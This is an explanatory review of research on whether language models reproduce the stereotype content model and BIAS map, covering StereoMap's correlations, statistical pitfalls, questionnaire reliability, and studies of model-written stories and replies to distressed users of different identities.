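#### Errors in the published figures

The most important error concerns competence and passive facilitation, one of the strongest links in the table. The human correlation is +0.77, and the models' correlations are also positive, so the models match people on this link. Jeoung and colleagues report a difference because they print the human figure as -0.77. Cuddy and colleagues give it with a plus sign in their 2008 review, and their text confirms that competence goes with more cooperation. A correlation of -0.77 would also contradict the theory, which they regarded their survey as supporting.

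Two of GPT-3.5's figures for contempt are also doubtful. The correlation with active harm is given as 0.51 and not marked as statistically significant, although a correlation that strong across so many groups would be highly significant. The correlation with passive harm is given as -0.51, which would mean that in GPT-3.5's answers, the groups that Americans despise more are excluded less. That is hard to believe, because in the same model's answers, groups that received more admiration and warmth were also excluded less. The two figures have the same digits, so there may be a copying or sign error. If the second should be +0.51, GPT-3.5's result agrees with the human one, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

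The significance marks are unreliable elsewhere too. For text-davinci-003, a correlation of 0.19 is marked as more significant than one of -0.20, which cannot be right if both cover the same groups. The correlations are therefore a better guide than the marks.

#### What holds

Six of the twelve links appear in all three models, and so does a seventh, between contempt and active harm, if GPT-3.5's figure is correct. The link between warmth and help is the most consistent, ranging from 0.63 to 0.66 in the models, compared with 0.73 in people. Admiration is linked to help at least as strongly in the models as in people, and competence is linked to cooperation about as strongly in both.

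The models also reproduce some of the contrast between active and passive treatment. In people, warmth predicts help much better than competence does (0.73 and 0.08). Warmth is also the better predictor in every model, but by a smaller margin. Bard comes closest to people (0.66 and 0.16). If the models had only learned that Americans treat well-regarded groups well, warmth and competence should predict help about equally.

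Contempt and active harm are less closely connected in the models' answers (0.30 to 0.55) than in people's (0.93). In the models' answers, Americans despise some groups but do not attack them nearly as much.

#### What fails

None of the models shows a meaningful positive correlation between envy and active harm. In text-davinci-003 the correlation is -0.20, so if anything, the model associated envied groups with less active harm. This failure is less serious than it seems, because the link was also weak in people, and StereoMap had no ratings of anger, the emotion that seemed to connect envy with attack.

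The models' failure to match the human pattern for pity is more serious. In people, pity is linked to both help and exclusion, but none of the models clearly shows both links. In text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, pity has no link to help. In Bard, its link to help is weak and its link to exclusion is close to zero.

Jeoung and colleagues summarize this as no significant pattern for pity across the models. That is fair if it means that no link holds in all three, but some links are fairly strong in GPT-3.5. There, pity was linked to less cooperation (-0.46) and more exclusion (0.36), much as in people, but not to more help, as it is in people.

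The cluster results suggest why. If a model reports that Americans most pity homeless people, drug addicts and criminals but seldom help them, pity and help cannot go together across groups. The problem may therefore be which groups the models identify as pitied, rather than what effects they attribute to pity.

In the models, emotions don't consistently predict treatment better than beliefs do, although this is also part of the theory. In text-davinci-003, competence correlates with cooperation more strongly than admiration does (0.81 and 0.73), while in Bard admiration correlates more strongly (0.74 and 0.61). Correlations between pairs of ratings can't test mediation in any case, so StereoMap leaves open whether the emotion ratings contribute anything to the treatment ratings beyond what the belief ratings do.

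### Closer to a scale from good to bad

The models differ most clearly from people in the correlation between warmth and passive harm, which is not one of the twelve predicted links. The correlation was weak in the telephone survey (-0.24) but is much stronger in the models, at -0.44 for text-davinci-003, -0.47 for Bard and -0.67 for GPT-3.5.

Warmth predicts passive harm better than competence does in all three models, whereas in people competence is by far the better predictor (-0.68). The models do not follow the BIAS map's rule that perceived competence governs neglect, which is the part of the map that matters most for groups that people like but don't respect.

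In Bard's answers, the correlation between competence and passive harm is only -0.15, so they describe almost as much exclusion of competent groups as of incompetent ones. A reader who relied on them would conclude that Americans exclude the groups they dislike, whereas the telephone survey suggests that Americans exclude the groups they think incapable, including elderly and disabled people whom they like.

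So the models' answers look closer to a single scale from good to bad, on which society treats the groups it approves of better in every way. The fit isn't complete, because on such a scale more competent groups should receive clearly less attack. In Bard's answers they received slightly more (a correlation of 0.24), and in GPT-3.5's answers competence made little difference (0.10). The answers seem to preserve the theory's distinction for active treatment and for cooperation, and to lose it mostly for exclusion.

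Part of the difference may come from the choice of groups. The telephone survey covered the four combinations of warmth and competence equally, so its warm groups were not especially likely to be competent. The list of 98 groups is not balanced this way and includes many near the two extremes. If a model usually rated the same groups as warm and competent, some of the effect of competence would be attributed to warmth. This could explain why warmth is associated with less exclusion, but it does not easily explain why warmth predicts exclusion better than competence does.

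### The reasons the models gave

Jeoung and colleagues also examined how the models justified their ratings of economic success. Bard tended to cite statistics, often naming the Census Bureau or the Pew Research Center. The two OpenAI models more often referred to public perception and the media. All three mentioned stigma and poverty for the bottom cluster, and discrimination for the cluster above it. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are aware of social inequality.

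"Awareness" may be too strong a word, since a model can repeat common explanations of inequality without those explanations affecting its ratings. The statistics that models produce also need checking. In one published example, Bard generated the claim that 60% of American women aged 25 and older had a bachelor's degree in 2021, compared with 56% of men. Both real shares were below 40%.

The answers show that the models could attribute a group's disadvantage to society while giving that group the lowest ratings. Jeoung and colleagues argue that the harm depends on how people use the model, and that encoding stereotypes is not a problem in itself. They recommend testing models on specific downstream tasks, such as summarising text or holding a conversation.

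### Newer models

More recent studies have each covered only part of StereoMap. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, from 2025, describes the BIAS map, but its survey of people and models covers only warmth and competence. Using the theory to infer emotions and treatment from a model's ratings would be risky, because the older models reported the most pity for groups in the quadrant where the theory expects contempt.

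*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* found negative correlations between warmth and competence in models' judgements of regional identities. This is some evidence that newer models do more than rank groups from good to bad, because a single scale of approval would have produced positive correlations. The negative correlations were about as strong in two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 (-0.55) and Qwen3.7-Plus (-0.54), as in Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. However, people from different regions probably differ less in status than doctors and homeless people do, and the same models might still rate the groups on StereoMap's list along something like a single scale. The regional result also covers only warmth and competence, so it does not show whether these models would now report that society helps and neglects the same groups.

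*SDARE-Bench* (2026), the closest newer work on emotions and treatment, tests how models detect and respond to stigma in conversations. It labels the models' replies separately for stereotype, prejudice and discrimination. The prejudice label records the main emotional stance: fear, disgust, anger, contempt, discomfort, patronising pity or none. The discrimination label records the main harmful tendency: withholding help, avoidance, coercive treatment, segregation or none.

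These labels distinguish contempt from patronising pity, which are easy to confuse. A reply shows contempt if it belittles or dismisses the person, and patronising pity if it treats them as helpless or lesser. With both labels on the same reply, researchers could check whether replies that show patronising pity also tend to withhold help or make decisions for the person.

But *SDARE-Bench* examines the tone and content of a model's own replies rather than asking the model to describe American society, as StereoMap did, so it does not repeat that study with newer models. Its labels also leave out envy, admiration and every kind of helpful treatment, so they could not capture the combination of help and exclusion that the older models failed to report.

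## What the correlations can and cannot show

Most of the evidence that language models link stereotypes to treatment is correlational. If a model's ratings of warmth and help correlate at 0.65, it tends to rate the groups it sees as warmer as also receiving more help. The correlation does not show whether the model learned a specific connection between warmth and help or only a general impression of which groups society approves of. Some of the correlation may also come from how researchers asked the questions.

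### A correlation worked by hand

Suppose a model rates six invented groups on how warm Americans think each group is and how much Americans help it. Researchers average each group's ratings over several runs, then replace the averages with ranks from 1 for the lowest to 6 for the highest.

| Invented group | Warmth rank | Help rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
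| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | -1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6. When no groups tie, Spearman's rho is

1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of groups. Here that is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

Rho depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every help rating would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between groups, so it would be the same whether group F got far more help than group A or barely more.

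There are 720 ways to rank six groups on help. Of these, 21 give a correlation of 0.83 or higher and another 21 give -0.83 or lower, so random ranks would produce a correlation this strong about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, so with six groups even a correlation of 0.83 narrowly misses the threshold.

The threshold for statistical significance falls as the number of groups or respondents rises. It is about 0.44 with 20 groups, 0.20 with 100 groups, and 0.08 with the 571 respondents to the American telephone survey. A significant correlation can therefore be very weak. At 0.20, one ranking accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other.

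These thresholds assume that each group adds independent evidence, but many of the 98 groups in StereoMap overlap. For example, the list has both "gay" and "homosexuals", as well as "poor", "lower-class", "unemployed" and "welfare recipients". A model that rates one group low will probably rate the groups that overlap with it low too, so the real threshold is somewhat above 0.20.

Small differences between correlations also mean little. The survey's correlation of 0.73 between warmth and help, based on 20 groups, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.89. A correlation of 0.65 over 98 groups has an interval from about 0.52 to 0.75, so the true correlations could easily be equal.

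### Groups, people and repeated runs

The survey's correlation of 0.73 between warmth and active facilitation is based on group averages. Across individual respondents, Cuddy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.47. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual answers, such as differences caused by one respondent's encounter with a rude lawyer or another's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

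Averaging doesn't always raise a correlation. The correlation between warmth and cooperation was 0.45 across groups and 0.53 across individuals. Perhaps some respondents gave generous ratings on every question and others gave harsh ones. That would create a correlation among individuals, but averaging the ratings for each group would mostly remove it.

StereoMap's correlations are also calculated across groups, so 0.73 is the right figure to compare them with. But a strong group-level correlation does not mean that individuals make the same connection. Groups that seem warmer could receive more help on average even if people who rated nurses as warmer did not report more help for nurses than other raters did.

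The sample size for StereoMap's correlations is the number of groups, not the number of groups times the ten runs of the model. Runs of the same model on the same prompt differ mainly because the program picks words partly at random, whereas people differ in age, background and experience. More runs give a better estimate of how that model tends to answer that prompt, but they don't bring the answer any closer to what Americans think.

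In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two runs were enough for stable scores, but averaging more runs did not make the scores more accurate.

Using several models helps only if they have different biases. The 2026 tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* used simulated data with a built-in bias towards long answers. The standard checks of agreement across prompts, models and runs failed to detect the bias because the simulated models shared it. Real models learn from overlapping collections of text, so agreement among three of them may also come from a shared bias.

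Some researchers try to create a varied sample by telling a model to answer in the role of many different people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, point out that the results may then depend on which people the researchers describe. Their own study treats each model as one individual, but they note that it is unclear whether a model is more like a person or a population.

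### A general liking for some groups

A model could produce many of the BIAS map's correlations without linking warmth to treatment specifically. For example, a model that has learned only that Americans like nurses and dislike criminals might rate liked groups higher on every good quality and lower on every bad one. It would then give nurses high warmth and low harm ratings, and criminals the reverse. Warmth and harm would be negatively correlated because both depend on liking.

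A partial correlation estimates how much of a link remains after accounting for a third measure. Let a be the correlation between warmth and harm, b the correlation between warmth and liking, and c the correlation between harm and liking. The partial correlation is

(a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²)).

For Bard, the correlation between warmth and passive harm was -0.47. Suppose, using invented figures, that liking correlates 0.70 with warmth and -0.60 with passive harm. The partial correlation, controlling for liking, is then (-0.47 + 0.42) / 0.57, or about -0.09, so almost none of the link remains. With weaker invented correlations of 0.40 and -0.30, it would be -0.40, and most of the link would remain.

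Jeoung and colleagues collected ratings that could replace these invented figures. After the trait questions, they asked each model how positively society views the group overall, but their published correlations do not account for this rating.

*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) gives a rough idea of the real correlations. In the study, GPT-3.5 listed 50 words that Americans would use to describe each group and, in a separate request, rated how positively society views the group. The warmth and competence of the words both predicted the rating, but together they accounted for only 14% of its variation. If warmth and liking had a correlation of 0.70, warmth alone would account for 49%, so 0.70 may be too high. However, warmth ratings on a five-point scale would probably follow liking more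 closely than lists of words do.

In other settings, one good quality does affect how models rate unrelated ones, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that adding a famous investor's or entrepreneur's endorsement to a prompt changed a model's ratings of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found a similar effect of attractiveness in models that process images. Qwen2 judged attractive people's traits significantly more favourably in 28 of 33 comparisons, LLaVA 1.5 in 32, and Pixtral in all 33.

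Questionnaires with different names can also measure much the same thing. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. A single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores and was partly related to how socially desirable the answers were. This finding is only a parallel to general liking for a group, because it concerns differences between models rather than between the groups they rate.

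Accounting for liking can also remove some of warmth's real effect on treatment. Cuddy and colleagues cite research in which warmth accounted for about twice as much of people's overall evaluations of others as competence did. If Americans like nurses because nurses seem warm, and treat them well because they like them, then liking is how warmth affects treatment. The formula gives -0.09 in this case too, so it can't show whether liking is part of the link between warmth and treatment or an alternative explanation for it.

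An experiment with an invented group, like the one Cuddy and colleagues ran with students, can better test whether treatment depends only on general liking. If it does, describing the group as warm or as competent should affect every kind of treatment. In the students' answers, each description affected only the kinds that the BIAS map predicts.

### Ratings in the same conversation

A model's earlier answers become part of the text it responds to, so a low rating on one question can lower its rating on the next. Question order can also affect people's answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a poll in which Bill Clinton's rating rose from 50% when pollsters asked about him first to 57% when they asked about him second, while Al Gore's fell from 68% to 60%.

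The simplest remedy is to ask each question in a new conversation. Sunkavalli found that when a model scored an essay on different skills, such as grammar and argument, in one reply, the scores reflected a shared general impression. Asking for each score separately only halved this halo effect, which suggests that some of the general impression comes from the model or the essay itself.

StereoMap asked about traits, emotions and treatment in separate prompts, so the correlations between them are less likely to result from one answer influencing another. But it collected all eight treatment ratings together, so a model's ratings of help and exclusion could influence each other. This could make treatment look more uniformly good or bad than if StereoMap had asked about each kind separately.

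Researchers who need to keep the questions together can randomise their order. *CAPE* (2025) found that grouping personality questions by trait significantly changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, but not those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Researchers therefore need to check each model for this effect.

### Missing groups

Models often refuse to answer questions about the most stigmatised groups, as Bard did in StereoMap. Leaving out these groups can change a correlation even if the other answers stay the same. In the worked example, dropping the two coldest groups, A and B, lowers rho from 0.83 to 0.60, but in other data the correlation could rise.

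More runs don't help if a model refuses every time. Nicolas and Caliskan had to drop Black people from their analysis of GPT-3.5 because the model returned only warnings. Researchers can report refusals for each group and recalculate the correlations with high and low values in place of the missing ratings. If the conclusion changes, the data can't support it. Asking about an invented group may also avoid refusals, since developers can't have trained a model to be careful about that group by name.

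Researchers can reduce refusals by insisting on a numerical answer, as Jung and colleagues did in their tests of sexism and racism. But a forced answer may differ from what the model would otherwise produce.

### Wording and answer options

Small changes to a prompt can affect answers more than the thing researchers want to measure. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 small models answer personality questionnaires as five different people, and varied the prompts without changing their meaning. On average, the answers to equivalent prompts differed by about half a point to one point on a five-point scale. For many questions, these changes had more effect than the choice of person.

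In most of the models, rewording the question had less effect than changing the instructions or the answer labels, for example from 1–5 to A–E. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers learned in training), far fewer than leading models have. The descriptions of the five people may also have said little about their personalities. The results justify testing larger models, but they don't show that those models have the same problem to the same degree.

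Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the questions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more, although the order should not affect the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B only 28% on the racism test.

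There is also evidence that questionnaires can work. *MindShift* (2025) gave a clinical personality inventory to models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families after adding descriptions that should raise or lower particular scores. The large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time.

Ratings can change without changing the correlations. If a new prompt raises every group's warmth rating by half a point, the ranks and rho stay the same. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet all 12 models had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Changes matter for StereoMap when they affect some groups more than others. To find such changes, researchers can use several wordings, reverse the scale in half of the prompts, and compare the correlations as well as the average ratings.

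### Psychology papers in the training data

The stereotype content model is a well-known theory, and training text probably includes many descriptions of it. A language model could reproduce the theory's predictions because it has learned the theory rather than because it has picked up the same associations from ordinary writing. In that case, a match with the human survey would not be independent evidence of those associations.

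*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for prior exposure to four common questionnaires on personality, values and morality. The models identified which trait a question measures with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. GPT-5 supplied a missing keyword from a question 79% of the time. When asked to produce a particular score on a questionnaire, it came within 0.1 points on average.

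Memorisation may not explain all of this, since anyone who understands English could guess that a question about being reserved measures extraversion. When Han and colleagues asked models to recall a question from its number, their answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real text, about the same as a short definition of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 scored 0.56, so memorisation may be a greater concern with newer models.

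StereoMap's results also suggest that the models it tested weren't simply repeating the theory, since they failed to reproduce the theory's well-known prediction that people both help and exclude the groups they pity. If a newer model did reproduce this prediction, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned more about American society or only more about psychological theory.

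Rewording the questions is a partial remedy. Jung and colleagues wrote new versions that the models could not have memorised, and the answers mostly stayed consistent, but rewording a question does not hide the theory behind it. Invented groups are a stronger test, especially if researchers describe what the group's members do and avoid the words "warm" and "competent". A model is less likely to repeat what textbooks say about an invented group of cheerful neighbours who often lose their jobs than about one described as "warm but incompetent".

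### Emotions between beliefs and treatment

Tests of whether emotions mediate between beliefs and treatment use the same reasoning as the partial correlation and share its weakness. Accounting for emotion would shrink the link between belief and treatment if beliefs affected treatment through emotion, but also if emotion came first and shaped both. Answers collected at one time can't rule out the second possibility.

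If the emotion ratings are noisy, accounting for them removes only part of the link between belief and treatment, so the belief appears to have a direct effect that it may not have. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that unreliable measurement of models undermines causal claims as well as scores. Answers to questions related to emotion can also be unreliable. When *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models a depression questionnaire, reversing the answer scale lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama enough to change the severity category.

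Randomly assigning the emotion, as Cuddy and colleagues did for their invented group, is a better test. With a model, a researcher can also change an earlier answer, which is impossible with a person. If the model rated pity as 5, the researcher can change the 5 to a 1 and have the model continue from there. If its rating of exclusion changes, the pity rating affected it. This would show only how one answer affects another, not that the model feels pity or that pity leads people to exclude others.

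### Many tests at once

StereoMap compared six beliefs and emotions with four kinds of treatment in three models, which makes 72 correlations. Even if no real links existed, three or four of them would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 98 groups, this raises the correlation needed to pass from about 0.20 to about 0.34. The correlations between warmth and help are all well above 0.34, but Bard's correlation between pity and help is below it, at 0.24.

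Significance alone is also a poor test of the theory. Cuddy and colleagues' table for the telephone survey has 48 correlations, half across groups and half across individuals. Of the 24 that the theory predicted, 23 were significant, but so were 15 of the other 24. A better test is whether the predicted links are stronger than the others, for instance whether warmth predicts help better than competence does.

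Researchers can avoid choosing the most attractive results by preregistering their study, which means recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Sunkavalli did this and reported two failed predictions. One was that the ranking of some models would reverse after adjusting for how harshly each model graded. Across 66 pairs of models, the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Without a preregistered plan, a researcher could have reported that pair as a discovery.

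### Comparing answers with behaviour

Even a reliable questionnaire may not predict what a model does. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared survey questions about risk with more realistic dilemmas. Models' scores on the two were positively correlated, but less strongly than their scores on two tests of the same kind, so some of the agreement between questionnaires seems to come from their shared format.

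The results for prejudice are worse. In the study by Jung and colleagues, models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias when they wrote reference letters and recommended neighbourhoods. Yet models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, which is usually a good sign when validating a questionnaire. So questionnaires can reproduce a human pattern of correlations and still give a misleading picture of a model's behaviour.

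Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter does not. Their questionnaires asked for the model's own opinions. StereoMap's questions about American society may be less likely to trigger that training, but Bard's refusals show that they still can.

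## What models write about groups and to their members

A questionnaire only shows how a model rates the qualities that researchers ask about. If the model lists words for a group, writes a story about a member or replies to a member's message, the text also shows which qualities it mentions unprompted. These tasks are closer to how people use chatbots, but they are harder to score because someone has to decide which words express warmth or competence, and whose opinion those words represent.

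### Fourteen topics

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B for 50 characteristics that most Americans would use to describe each of 87 groups, including nurses, bankers, goths and Buddhists. The researchers used several terms for most groups, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for the rich.

They sorted the answers in two ways. First, they used a computer to group the answers by similarity of meaning. Statistical checks supported either 2 clusters or 59, and they chose 59 to keep more of the variety. Then they matched the answers to dictionaries in which psychologists have sorted more than 15,700 terms by topic. "Amicable" and "unfriendly", for instance, both come under sociability.

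The result was 14 topics. Sociability and morality are the two parts of warmth, and ability and assertiveness are the two parts of competence. The other ten are status, political and religious beliefs, appearance, emotion, health, occupation, deviance (how unusual a group seems), geography, family and membership of other social groups. The 14 topics covered 88% to 94% of each model's answers, while warmth and competence alone covered 54% to 63%.

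*What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), the published version of the study, added ChatGPT 4.5 and found largely the same topics across models. It also reports that the lists predict how models write stories about the same groups, so they seem to reflect more than the wording of one prompt.

This result doesn't contradict the BIAS map, in which warmth and competence largely determine how people treat a group but need not cover everything people believe about it. The four parts of warmth and competence were also the most common topics in the models' answers, as they are in people's. But other beliefs may affect treatment too. Nicolas and Caliskan note that in earlier research with people, stereotypes about health helped predict which groups participants would put first for guaranteed access to health care. Two groups seen as equally warm and competent could differ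 a lot in the stereotypes about their health.

For language models, the evidence that the extra topics matter is weaker. The researchers used each model's words to predict its rating of how positively society views a group. The pleasantness of the words alone accounted for 24% to 29% of the variation in ratings, and adding all the topics raised this to between 34% and 53%. The added topics included warmth and competence, so some of the improvement may come from those two. The test also covered only general approval, not help or exclusion.

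The models' words were more positive than people's. On a scale from -1 to +1, people's words about health averaged -0.31, while GPT-3.5's averaged +0.18. Across all topics, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral leaned positive and Llama 3 was close to neutral. The researchers used a version of Llama 3 that had not been trained to be a chatbot, which may explain much of the difference. Chatbot training did not make the models describe all groups equally well, and they still described poor people less favorably than rich people on most topics.

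### How much of a stereotype is about competence

In a separate 2024 article, Nicolas and Caliskan distinguish a stereotype's direction from its representativeness, which a rating can't separate. Direction is whether the stereotype describes a group as competent or incompetent (or warm or cold). Representativeness is how much of the stereotype is about competence.

Suppose a model lists 50 words for each of two invented groups. For group A, 30 of the words are about competence, 24 favourable ("clever") and 6 unfavourable ("clumsy"). For group B, only 5 are about competence, 4 favourable and 1 unfavourable.

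| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: (favourable − unfavourable) / words about competence | (24 − 6) / 30 = 0.6 | (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 |
| Representativeness: words about competence / all words | 30 / 50 = 0.6 | 5 / 50 = 0.1 |

The groups look equally competent by direction, but competence is central to the stereotype of A and marginal to that of B.

Many pairs of groups in GPT-3.5's answers had a similar direction but differed in representativeness, the share of words about a trait. Engineers and musicians had a similar direction for competence, but more of the words for engineers were about competence. The model described welfare recipients and unemployed people as about equally cold, but coldness was a much bigger part of its description of welfare recipients. Across all groups, direction accounted for only 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence.

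The two were more closely related when the researchers used surnames instead of group labels (37% and 27%), but they still differed. The words for Hispanic and white surnames were about equally favourable on competence, but 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames were about competence, compared with 43% for white surnames. A developer who checked only whether the model calls Hispanic people incompetent would miss this difference.

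Representativeness also affected how much direction mattered. When competence made up a large share of a group's words, its direction was clearly linked to how positive society's view of the group was in GPT-3.5's answers, but there was no detectable link when the share was small. Treatment might follow a similar pattern, with low perceived competence leading to neglect mainly when competence is what comes to mind about a group. StereoMap's ratings measured only direction, so they could not show this pattern.

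### From ratings to stories

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ruby Ostrow and Adam Lopez used ratings, word lists and stories to study the same seven groups: women, men, and heterosexual, gay, lesbian, bisexual and nonbinary people. In 2024, they asked 97 English speakers how society views these groups. They put similar questions to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of LLaMA 2. Newer models have since replaced all three.

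People rated women as the warmest group and men as the most competent. They rated heterosexuals high on both and nonbinary people low on both, with gay, lesbian and bisexual people in between. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 produced a similar pattern. In Gemini's ratings, groups that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence. These questions covered only positive traits, because pilot tests showed that models generally refuse to rate groups on negative ones.

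The models' own words for groups were more positive than people's. People most often described nonbinary people as "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". GPT-3.5 most often described them as "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive", even though it had rated them lowest on competence. Someone who saw only GPT-3.5's words would expect its ratings of the group to be much higher.

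The researchers then had the models describe imaginary members of each group or write stories about them, and collected 50 texts per group. Many of the texts about minorities described suffering. In these texts, people whisper about a nonbinary character, a lesbian faces discrimination all her life, and villagers condemn a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. All three models often used words about struggle when writing about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians.

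Ratings of warmth or competence would miss this theme, because a story can present a persecuted character as kind and capable and still suggest that persecution is the main thing to know about such people. The tone may be closer to pity than to contempt, though the study did not measure emotions. The study also had no human-written stories for comparison, so it can't show whether the models emphasize hardship more than people do.

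#### Scoring the stories

The researchers measured warmth and competence in the stories by looking up the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same family of dictionaries that Nicolas and Caliskan used. Those dictionaries had covered only 45% of the different words in the earlier lists. For words that weren't in the dictionaries, the researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a word as a list of numbers. They counted a word towards warmth if its numbers were similar enough to the average for words like "friendly" and "sincere", and they measured competence the same way.

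By this measure, groups that people had rated as more competent tended to have more competence words in their stories, but the match was looser than for the ratings. It is also hard to interpret because the researchers describe no step for separating "kind" from "cruel" in the stories, so their percentages are closer to measuring representativeness than direction. Embeddings make this worse, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences and get similar numbers.

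With so few texts, a single plot can also affect the results. For example, "dragon" was one of the most distinctive words in GPT-3.5's texts about men.

### Whose opinion a sentence expresses

Counting words works best on lists, where each word describes the group. In a story, "deviant" may express the view of a hostile villager whom the narrator condemns, but it gets the same dictionary score as it would in a list.

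One alternative is to score whole sentences. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) presents 1,633 examples, each pairing a sentence with a politician or group it mentions. Most of the sentences come from social media. Four to seven people rated how much trust, sociability and competence each sentence attributes to its target, from -3 to +3. A post calling Hillary Clinton a conniving liar and a cheat scored -3 for trust and sociability but +1 for competence, perhaps because "conniving" implies some skill.

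Raters often disagreed, especially about competence. Between two random halves of the raters, average scores correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Automatic methods also had the most trouble with competence. The best of them gave the exact score 43% of the time for trust, 46% for sociability and 36% for competence. When they only had to choose between low, neutral and high, the best results were 86%, 83% and 74%. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, did not consistently beat the older GPT-4o. Today's leading models may do better, but disagreement among raters limits how closely any method can match their scores.

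This is a problem for tests of the BIAS map, which predicts neglect from competence. A weak link between competence and exclusion in free text could just mean that competence was measured poorly.

The posts also show that warmth and competence are hard to separate in ordinary political writing. Trust and competence scores correlated at 0.67. Mostly different people rated the two, so one rater's general impression of a post can't explain much of the correlation. A general liking for some groups could explain part of StereoMap's correlations, and text like this may be one source of that liking.

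### Replies to people in distress

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested whether the identity of someone in distress changes how a model replies to them. They took 1,154 social media posts about suicide or self-harm and 153 about loneliness or lack of love, and excluded any that already mentioned an identity such as race, religion or disability. Then they added one sentence to the start of the posts, such as "I'm Black." or "I'm an immigrant."

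The researchers tested nine marginalised identities and four majority ones (straight, cisgender, white and Christian). For comparison, they also added "I'm a student." or "I'm a teacher." to the post, or left it unchanged. Six models answered every version: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and MedGemma, a small medical model. The researchers mainly examined whether a reply presented the identity as a cause of the person's distress when nothing in the post supported this.

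Some replies described the writer's problem differently depending on the writer's group. One writer had recently had surgery and was worried about rent and a relationship. When this writer was white, the reply mentioned "financial worries", but when the writer was an immigrant, it mentioned "your immigration status" instead. In another pair, the reply to a straight writer referred to shame about emotions, while the reply to a bisexual writer referred to shame about bisexuality.

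The table gives results for some of the identities, averaged over the six models. The last column shows how often replies to the Reddit posts about suicide offered a resource for the person's group, such as a helpline for trans people.

| Added identity | Blamed for distress: suicide posts (Reddit) | Blamed for distress: loneliness posts (Reddit) | Blamed for distress: self-harm posts | Group-specific resource |
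|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| White | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Student | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The averages combine models that differed widely. Gemini-3.8-Flash linked immigrants' distress to being an immigrant in 34% of its replies to the self-harm posts, compared with 20% for Qwen3.5-9B. Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to any identity.

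Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged the replies. One researcher checked 50 of its judgements, agreed with 24 of the 25 flags, and found no missed cases among the 25 unflagged replies. This suggests that false alarms were rare. But with only 25 unflagged replies checked, up to about 11% of all unflagged replies could be missed cases, so the true percentages could be a good deal higher than those in the table.

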